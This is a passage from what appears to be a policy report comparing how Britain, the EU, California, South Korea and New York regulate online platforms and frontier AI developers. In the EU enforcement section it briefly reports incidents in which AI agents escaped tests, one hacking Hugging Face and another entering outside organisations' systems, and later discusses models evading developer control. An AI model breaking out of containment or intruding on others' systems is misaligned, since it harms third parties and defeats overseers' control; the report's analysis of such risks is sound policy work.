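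Griffiths asked the Lords committee to consider changes that would let Ofcom:

- seek an order against a site that has stopped breaching the Act but could easily start again
- seek an order because a company has not paid a fine
- get an interim order on suspicion of a breach, if the matter is urgent and the public could suffer serious harm
- extend an order to copies of a site without going back to court
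- order a company to take interim action itself in an urgent case

An order against a site that could easily resume would have dealt with the suicide forum. Orders for unpaid fines would probably achieve less, since a site that has blocked Britain has no British income to lose. They would mainly threaten sites that have added age checks and want to keep trading in Britain. Interim orders made on suspicion pose the greatest risk to free expression, because a court could block a lawful site before Ofcom had proved a breach. Griffiths accepted that a power to order urgent action would need limits and safeguards.

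### Bargaining with the largest platforms

The largest companies usually have assets in Britain, so Ofcom could collect a fine from them, but it has mostly negotiated with them instead. Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) reports that Snap, Meta and Roblox agreed in May to new measures against grooming. Also in May, X made public commitments on illegal hate and terrorist content, after Ofcom had reviewed evidence from several campaign groups.

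Under the terms set out in Ofcom (2026), X would review suspected illegal hate and terrorist posts reported through its dedicated UK tool within 24 hours on average, measured over three months, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X would also withhold accounts in the UK that it found to be run by or for banned terrorist organisations, and consult experts about its reporting system. It would send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

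X promised only to review posts within these times, although Good Law Project's *Ofcom to take action against X over illegal posts following our complaint* describes them as deadlines for removing posts. If X reviews a terrorist post in an hour and wrongly leaves it up, the post still counts towards the target. The average also allows long delays. X could review 90 of every 100 reports in two hours each, take nine days over each of the other ten and still meet both targets.

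The first quarterly report, in October, had roughly the weakness these terms made likely. X met its targets for speed, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively it removed illegal material, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* adds that the same content seems to reappear, that experts gave mixed accounts of working with X, and that Ofcom will check X's figures with its own tests. Still, within five months Ofcom had performance data and signs of faster reviews, which a formal investigation might not have produced by then.

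Ofcom has also begun to use formal powers against large companies. In April 2026 it opened an investigation into Telegram after reports of child abuse material on the platform. On 6 October it opened its first investigation into Meta, over whether the company adequately assessed the risks of Instants, an Instagram feature, before launching it (Ofcom, 2026). The Meta case is especially relevant to the argument about broad duties because it concerns the company's own judgement about a new product rather than a measure in a code. If Ofcom finds a breach, other companies will have more reason to take their risk assessments seriously.

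### What the companies are challenging

Cheshire told MPs that Meta was engaging with Ofcom "despite suing us three times". He also said one of two Ofcom lawyers was in court against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. The three cases concern Ofcom's information, its money and its choice of which services have the most duties.

| Claimants | What they contest | Position at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
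| Meta, TikTok and X | Demands for data on content moderation | High Court dismissed the claim on 30 October |
| Meta | How Ofcom calculates fees and maximum fines | Heard in October, awaiting judgment |
| Meta | The category in which Ofcom placed WhatsApp | Not yet decided |

In February 2026 Ofcom asked Meta, TikTok and X for figures such as how many posts they had removed and how many users had seen harmful content. X called it the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator and said it would cost millions of pounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). The court rejected the argument that the demands were disproportionate.

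The Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) describes two of the other arguments. The companies said that Ofcom was evading the limits of a separate part of the Act, which requires some services to publish transparency reports. The judges answered that those reports inform the public, whereas Ofcom wanted this information for its own work. TikTok also argued that Ofcom had decided as early as 2024 to build a database and then looked for a justification. The judges accepted that Ofcom may have wanted the data for some time, but found that it had consulted the companies with an open mind.

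This ruling could matter more than any fine so far, because the companies' own figures would give Ofcom evidence it has lacked when writing its codes and measuring exposure to harmful content. But the case has caused delay, since the judgment came about eight months after the demands.

Meta's case over how Ofcom calculates fees and maximum fines could have larger consequences. Ofcom bases both on worldwide revenue from regulated services, while Meta wants it to count only revenue connected with the UK. If a company earned £100 billion from such services worldwide and £5 billion of it in Britain, the change would cut its maximum fine from £10 billion to £500 million. Meta also objects that Ofcom adds up revenue for each provider instead of each service, and that it uses a wider definition of revenue when companies in a group share liability.

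Meta's lawyers argue that the present method of setting fees could leave companies like it paying "the vast majority of Ofcom's costs". Linklaters, which acts for Meta, puts those costs at about £88 million for 2026/27. Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula* reports Meta's claim that Ofcom gave itself power to fine at an "unprecedented level of magnitude". Ofcom replies that its rules only set a maximum fine. *Meta challenges Ofcom’s online safety fine maths in UK court* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one media law academic thought Meta's broadest argument would be hard to sustain. If Meta wins, Ofcom may have to refund fees and rewrite the rules.

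American officials have also put pressure on the British system. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, warned more than a dozen technology companies that they might break American law if they censored Americans to comply with foreign rules such as the Online Safety Act. That month the message board 4chan sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing platforms to censor Americans. One was Imran Ahmed, whose Center for Countering Digital Hate gave Ofcom evidence about hate and terrorist content.

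Ofcom has since opened its cases against X and Meta, so this pressure has not stopped it from investigating American companies. The pressure could still affect how soon Ofcom decides or how much it fines, but no public evidence shows that it has.

### Slow cases and lost cases

Critics think Ofcom has been timid. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee, introducing its hearing with Ofcom in September 2026, noted criticism of Ofcom's approach as "slow" and "reactive". Danny Stone of the Antisemitism Policy Trust welcomed X's commitments but said his group had called on Ofcom to be "bolder". 5Rights Foundation, which is supporting Ofcom in the case about fines, warned that the Act "cannot be a paper tiger". Ofcom has also spent far more on online safety than it has imposed in fines, although much of the money paid for preparing the regime. A minister put the spending since 2020 at about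 £281 million in a written answer of April 2026.

Cheshire answered that Ofcom was "not going to take stupid risk profiles on key legal cases", because much of its work is legally disputed and hard to investigate. He thought better communication would partly correct the impression that Ofcom is slow. In January, Ofcom took a similar line on blocking X. Officials said the case would have to clear a "high bar", as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’*. Ofcom seems to reason that losing a case, which could narrow the law for every company, would be worse than a delay in protecting people from one.

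Waiting to bring a case is worthwhile only if it improves Ofcom's chances enough to make up for the delay. Suppose Ofcom has a 60% chance of winning now, and a win would protect users for the ten years that a risky feature will exist. Waiting a year loses one of those years, so the extra preparation must raise the chance of winning above about 67%. If the feature will exist for only three years, the chance must rise above 90%. The danger of setting a bad precedent is a further reason to wait, but Parliament can reverse a precedent, and waiting loses a much larger share of the protection when products change quickly.

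Ofcom's legal position is also stronger than its caution suggests. Companies must appeal its enforcement decisions to the Upper Tribunal, which, as Linklaters explains, considers whether Ofcom acted lawfully and rationally without rehearing the whole case. Ofcom would be most open to challenge on the meaning of the Act, as in a judicial review of the codes, but the Meta case seems to depend mainly on how Ofcom weighs the evidence.

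The X and Meta investigations should provide the best evidence on who is right. If Ofcom finds breaches, imposes fines large enough to matter and defends them on appeal, its patience will look justified. If it closes the cases with promises like X's, or takes so long that the companies have replaced the products, the critics will have the better argument. A perfect record in court would not settle the question, because Ofcom could achieve one by bringing only cases it was sure to win.

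Ofcom could also test directly whether negotiation works. It plans a large-scale analysis of how quickly and effectively X and other platforms deal with illegal hate and terrorist content. If it compared X with platforms that made no such commitments, both before and after May 2026, it could better judge whether the commitments changed anything beyond the speed of X's reviews.

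## Do laws written for AI leave less to interpret?

The European Union, California and South Korea all wrote laws with AI developers in mind, so nobody there has to decide whether a chatbot fits a definition of social media, but somebody still has to decide what safety requires. EU legislators wrote a duty about as broad as Britain's and left the detail to a code of practice. California's law lets each developer write its own safety plan and requires the developer to follow it. South Korea's law left the scope of its safety duty to a government decree, and under that decree the duty applied to no model when the law took effect.

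### The EU's duty to deal with "systemic risk"

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. Most of it concerns uses of AI, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, and Article 55 applies to the most capable of these. Providers must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that run them.

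The EU AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk leaves at least as much to interpret as section 10 of the Online Safety Act. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models and requires a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". A pandemic, a rigged election and widespread discrimination in hiring could all qualify. Article 55 does not state how much mitigation is enough.

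Legislators were more precise about whom the duty covers. They presumed that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or expecting to reach it, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

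The European Commission, which enforces these duties through its AI Office, has also published its own interpretation of them in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It promises to base enforcement on that interpretation, but accepts that it will always have to assess each case individually and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies therefore have the same kind of guidance that Ofcom gives, with the same uncertainty about whether a court would agree with it.

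### A code that outsiders wrote

Ofcom drafts its own codes, whereas the Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Almost 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaigners, signed up to comment. The experts went through three drafts and published the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the statutory deadline.

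Despite the delay, the EU's duties applied from 2 August 2025, a year after the Act came into force, because the EU, unlike the British Parliament, had not tied the start of its duties to the code. The Commission could not enforce the duties for another year, which gave companies time to adapt.

The code is voluntary. A company that signs its safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, commits to adopt a framework for keeping those risks "acceptable" and to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before releasing it in the EU. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the company must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers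 to test and secure frontier models.

British campaigners have complained that Ofcom's codes freeze safety at current practice. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of the EU code, was written to avoid this. It will often require a company to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk, so the required standard rises as methods improve without anyone amending the code.

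A company that follows the code also gets less protection than section 49 gives in Britain. It can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence. The Commission can still object if a company follows every measure but leaves a known danger in place.

The drawback is less certainty. Each company sets its own criteria for an "acceptable" risk and has to justify them. One developer could accept a 1% chance that its model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, while another accepts only 0.1%. The code sets no figure for deciding which is wrong, and few people outside the companies could check either estimate.

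### Which risks a company must assess

Everyone who signs the safety chapter must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Earlier drafts also included large-scale discrimination, but in March 2025 the drafters moved it, along with other threats to fundamental rights, to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes the revisions in general to stakeholder feedback.

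Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that its definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights, so a voluntary code could not treat risks to them as optional. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process over the code's weak treatment of threats to reliable information. The final code partly met these objections. Besides the four compulsory risks, companies must look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, and deal with any they judge to be systemic.

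This is close to the measure Woods and Walsh wanted Ofcom to adopt. But a company that would rather not address discrimination can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it.

The drafters had a reasonable case for a short list. Researchers have some idea of how to test whether a model helps people build weapons, but measuring how a general-purpose model affects equality across a continent is much harder. The Act also has separate rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For now, job applicants cannot rely on those rules for the protection campaigners wanted from the code.

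Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that investigate lobbying, also objected to how the drafters worked. They complained in 2025 that model developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, while civil society mostly took part in large online meetings where people submitted questions and voted on which should be answered. The chairs needed to hear from developers, who knew most about testing models. Ofcom depends on companies for evidence in much the same way. But if developers can explain privately which measures are impractical, others need a comparable chance to dispute those claims. It is hard to tell how much the workshops changed the text, because governments and independent experts were also pressing the drafters.

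Industry was not satisfied either. Shortly before the code appeared, more than 40 European business leaders asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign still has the duties in Article 55 and must show in some other way that it meets them.

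### The Commission's first months of enforcement

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it will use some of them. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to the source code and the weights, and as much access as the developer gives its own staff. It can also appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what they tested.

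The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There need only be an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the company has probably broken the Act. Ofcom has asked Parliament for a similar way to act quickly on suspicion.

The AI Office began with formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates the first ones to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and notes that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

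Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a first request can receive a second, and then a fine if it still does not reply.

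These letters went out during a run of incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told a press briefing on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), summarising a Euronews report, links these requests to two incidents: an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

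### A model that escapes before its release

These incidents have exposed a gap similar to the one Britain has with chatbots. The AI Act regulates products, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A model that breaks into another company's computers during a test may not yet be a product. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the Act covers models that escape.

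*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

The Act's text partly supports both sides. Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's "development", which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. Article 2 also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from its exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, which do not include an escape.

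The Commission's position is strong if the developer later releases the same model in the EU, because the developer must by then have assessed the model's risks and could hardly leave out a breakout. Its position is weakest for a model that the developer keeps for its own use or abandons. Such a model might do just as much damage, but the Commission would have no product to recall. Companies can also exploit the speed of the industry. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut one model down and is using another. He suggested requiring safeguards such as cutting off internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

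Reporting has also been patchy. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone so far for breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose AI.

The AI Office has few staff for its work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Unlike Ofcom, the AI Office has only a few dozen model providers to oversee, but each may need months of expert testing. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

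The EU has written a specific rule for one harm. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The ban applies whether or not anyone shares the image, so it can cover a standalone image generator, which Britain's duties on illegal content missed. Legislators did not need a broad duty because they already knew exactly which product they wanted to stop.

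### California makes developers keep their own promises

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have given developers a broad duty to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this limit could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

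SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most strictly to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they:

- decide which abilities would make a model catastrophically dangerous
- test for those abilities and reduce the risk
- use outside evaluators
- protect unreleased models from theft
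- manage the risk from models they use internally

A large developer must publish a report summarising its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. Employees who raise concerns get legal protection.

The statute defines catastrophic risk in detail. The model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Developers therefore have much less doubt about which harms count than developers in Europe do.

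Under California's SB 53, a company has almost complete freedom over what to do about catastrophic risks. No agency approves its safety framework, prescribes a test or can stop a release under the law. The Attorney General can sue a company that fails to publish its framework, breaks it or makes false statements about catastrophic risk, for up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, compared with 3% in the EU.

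A developer's own wording can be as hard to interpret as a statute's. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for a model that could also act autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

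Such disputes give developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to a precise test can break the law by skipping it, but a promise to "consider appropriate evaluations" is hard to break. Newspapers, customers and rival companies may notice a vague framework, but SB 53 gives the state little power to demand a better one.

The reporting rules are more exact, but also narrower than they first appear. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control or theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an agent escaped a test and broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the developer would probably have to report it only if the agent had deceived the developer to get around the controls, in a way that showed a materially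 greater risk of catastrophe.

Technology trade groups opposed SB 53, objecting that it added another set of state rules for companies that operate nationally, while Anthropic endorsed it. The law's future depends partly on Congress, where some proposals for a federal AI law would override state laws. New York has passed a similar law on frontier developers.

### South Korea's decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 32, a company whose AI system was trained with more than a set amount of computation must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The duty is broad, much like the EU's, but the National Assembly left the computation threshold to a presidential decree.

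The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and added two conditions. The system must use the most advanced technology, and it must pose a risk of serious and widespread effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A model has to meet all three requirements, and officials acknowledged when the Act took effect that no model in the world did.

Ofcom has never interpreted a duty so that nobody owed it, though its critics accuse it of reading its duties narrowly. The decree is also open to a legal objection. Under Article 32, the government was to set an amount of computation, and this did not obviously allow it to add tests of technology and risk. The risk test is especially awkward because the duty is meant to make companies find out what the risks are. Under the decree, a company may not have to look for a danger until somebody has shown that it is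 serious.

South Korean civil society groups argued that the law did little to protect people affected by AI systems. The National Human Rights Commission criticised the decree for its unclear definitions, particularly of "high-impact" AI, the Act's term for systems used in fields such as healthcare and hiring. Start-ups also complained about vagueness, mainly because they feared breaking rules they could not understand.

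The government wanted to help a domestic industry catch up with American and Chinese companies, and promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about £15,000, which is trivial for a company that can afford 10²⁶ operations of computing. If a company breached the safety duty, the ministry would first have to order it to correct the breach, and could fine it only if it ignored the order.

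### Counting operations

All three laws use computation to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. They measure it in operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so a developer would need about 1,160 such chips to reach the EU's threshold in that time and about 11,600 to reach California's. Computation appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

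The laws do not count in the same way.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶, plus two other conditions |
| What counts | Pre-training, fine-tuning and making synthetic training data | The original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Cumulative computation used in training |
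| Can a regulator add a model below the line? | Yes, the Commission can designate it | No, the legislature would have to change the law | No, but the government can amend the decree |

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's main training run, 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning (training the model by rewarding good answers), and 3 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data, meaning training examples written by another model. The EU's method, described in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, counts all three, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, eleven times the EU's threshold. California's SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so a lawyer there could reasonably count only 8 × 10²⁵. That is a fifth below California's threshold, so on this count the model would not be a frontier model there.

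If the developer then distills this model, meaning it uses the model to train a smaller, cheaper copy, with only 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the copy's own training would be at half the EU's threshold. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the original model's computation counts toward the distilled model's total. The copy would therefore still be above the threshold in the EU. In California it would probably count as a new model, far below the state's threshold.

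The EU also has a rule for companies that modify somebody else's model. If the original model had systemic risk and a company cannot find out how much computation it took, the company takes on the developer's duties once it uses a third of the threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

These differences matter because Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this in December 2026 in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier", where he attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms.

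Some of the world's most capable models therefore fall below the line in California and South Korea. "Most" implies that at least one Claude model is above it, so Anthropic would still need a published framework in California. But SB 53's duties to publish a report on each release and to report incidents apply only to frontier models as the law defines them. If a model below the line caused a catastrophe, Anthropic would have no duty under SB 53 to report it. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a less careful company could lawfully publish none. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly out of concern that it overlooked smaller models, but SB 53, which he later signed, has the same weakness.

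The EU's lower threshold should hold for longer, but not indefinitely. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2027, 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2029, which is under the EU's threshold. Developers may well use the savings to train larger models and stay above it, but by 2029 companies with far smaller budgets could build models with the 2026 model's abilities, which would be just as dangerous.

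The Commission calls training computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and the Act allows for this. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the quality of its training data and the number of its users, and its scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert it to candidates. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new Act. The Act gives the Commission this discretion explicitly, whereas in the Wikipedia case ministers had a rigid definition and Ofcom had to find a sensible reading of it.

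California's Department of Technology will begin reviewing SB 53's definitions in 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. It will also have trouble working out where to set the computation threshold. Kaplan noted that outside estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high, so even well-informed outsiders cannot tell which models exceed 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 gives no agency a routine power to inspect a developer's training records, whereas the European Commission can demand the figures and fine a company that supplies false ones.

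## What overseeing frontier AI requires, and what existing regulators have

Access to a developer's records is only part of what an overseer of frontier models needs. The full list has at least five items:

- legal reach, meaning powers over the company that builds a model as well as the businesses that use it
- access to unreleased models and to the developer's internal records
- technical staff who can test a model and notice what the developer's own tests missed
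- power to act before release, for instance by ordering a delay
- a remit that crosses sectors, since one model can affect banks, hospitals and power stations

Expert staff, access and power depend on each other. Expert staff without access have to trust what the developer tells them, and an overseer with expert staff and access but no power can only give warnings.

The British government thinks most AI does not need this kind of overseer. In April, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that regulators should deal with the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use, and that the government would help them build their skills (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). His wording leaves room for an exception for frontier models, but no British law makes one.

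### Finance and medicine

Since 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, insurers and financial advisers, has enforced a broad Consumer Duty that requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". The FCA argues that its existing rules are flexible enough to cover AI, according to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*. A bank whose AI tool treated vulnerable customers unfairly could breach the Consumer Duty even though the duty does not mention AI.

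The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for waiting to see what happened. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reports that the committee asked the FCA to explain in detail, before 2027, what consumer protection rules mean for firms that use AI and how well senior managers must understand it. The request was reasonable because thousands of firms have the same question, and Kaplow's analysis favours detailed rules for questions that come up often.

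The committee also asked the FCA and the Bank to run stress tests for market shocks that automated systems might trigger. Sector regulators are well placed to do this. If twenty banks used the same model to decide when to sell, and it reacted to bad news the same way at each, they might all sell at once. A developer testing the model in isolation would not see that danger.

The FCA's weakness is that its Consumer Duty applies only to firms it authorises. The duty protects someone who asks their bank's adviser where to put their pension, but probably not someone who asks ChatGPT. SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026) lists unregulated financial advice from such tools among the committee's concerns. The Treasury can designate a company outside finance, such as an AI developer, as a "critical third party", which lets financial regulators oversee the services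 it supplies to the industry but not its other services. When the committee reported, about a year after this scheme began, the Treasury had not designated any companies.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can act earlier, because medical devices must meet safety requirements before they can be sold. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis. The MHRA said in 2023 that a large language model developed or adapted for medical use would probably count, while a general-purpose one probably would not. It has since opened the AI Airlock, a scheme for working out with manufacturers how to gather evidence on AI devices, and set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare.

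A company that sells a diagnostic assistant therefore has to show that the assistant is safe, but the developer of the general-purpose model inside it does not have to do the same for the model, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. This gives the developer a reason not to describe its model as medical, much as a companion app can avoid age checks by not producing pornography.

The Health and Safety Executive may have the widest remit of any existing British regulator. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 protects people whom an employer's business may endanger, whatever the employer makes. In principle, it could apply to an AI company's British laboratory if the laboratory's models put lives at risk. It would not cover stolen data or a hacked website, though, and the regulator does not appear to have used it against an AI developer.

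### Experts without powers

The AI Security Institute has the expertise and the cross-sector remit that these regulators lack. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, reports that it has more than 100 technical specialists, and by April it had tested over 30 models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and attracted skilled people despite paying less than private companies.

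They also point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that its access to unreleased models has been under threat. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent the previous few weeks working with the developers and the US government to keep that access. The talks had included a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. The talks succeeded, and the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but few other inspectors have to rely on diplomacy for access.

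The institute also cannot act on what it finds. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company's safety assessment differs from the public one. If the institute concluded that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the developer disagreed, the developer could release it anyway. Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), but no British law required them to comply.

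Early in its term, the Labour government promised to put the UK's AI Security Institute on a statutory footing. Even then, the aim was to strengthen voluntary collaboration with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Developers may be less willing to show a model to officials who could use what they find against them.

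The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is already before Parliament and protects essential services such as hospitals and water companies, could change this. In October the government said it was considering how the bill could also deal with loss of control over AI and the reporting of near misses. Within about two weeks it tabled a new clause. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Elle Smith (2026) reads the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

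If this reading is right, the clause would provide both legal reach and access. It was not yet law in mid-November, when Cavanaugh and Camilleri, like the committee of MPs, said the institute still relied on goodwill. It would also be hard to use against an unwilling company, because most developers of the most advanced models are in the United States and China, and Ofcom has already struggled to collect fines from companies overseas.

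### New York's financial regulator

New York has placed oversight of frontier AI within its financial regulator. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". British critics make the same complaint about the Online Safety Act, but in New York it led to changes before the law took effect.

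Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of it follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. However, New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The heaviest duties apply from a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, and a $3 million fine is 0.6% of that amount.

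The biggest difference is the regulator. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will have the power to make detailed rules. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, points out that the department's authority over large AI developers is "not just those in financial services". New York has therefore given an existing regulator a new remit over developers in any industry, rather than adopting the sector model.

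This saves the state from setting up a new agency, and the department already enforces cybersecurity rules and handles companies' confidential information. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, an article for the law and national security website Lawfare, Keshav Narayan (2026) suggests that states could share confidential reports on frontier AI through an existing platform for financial regulators.

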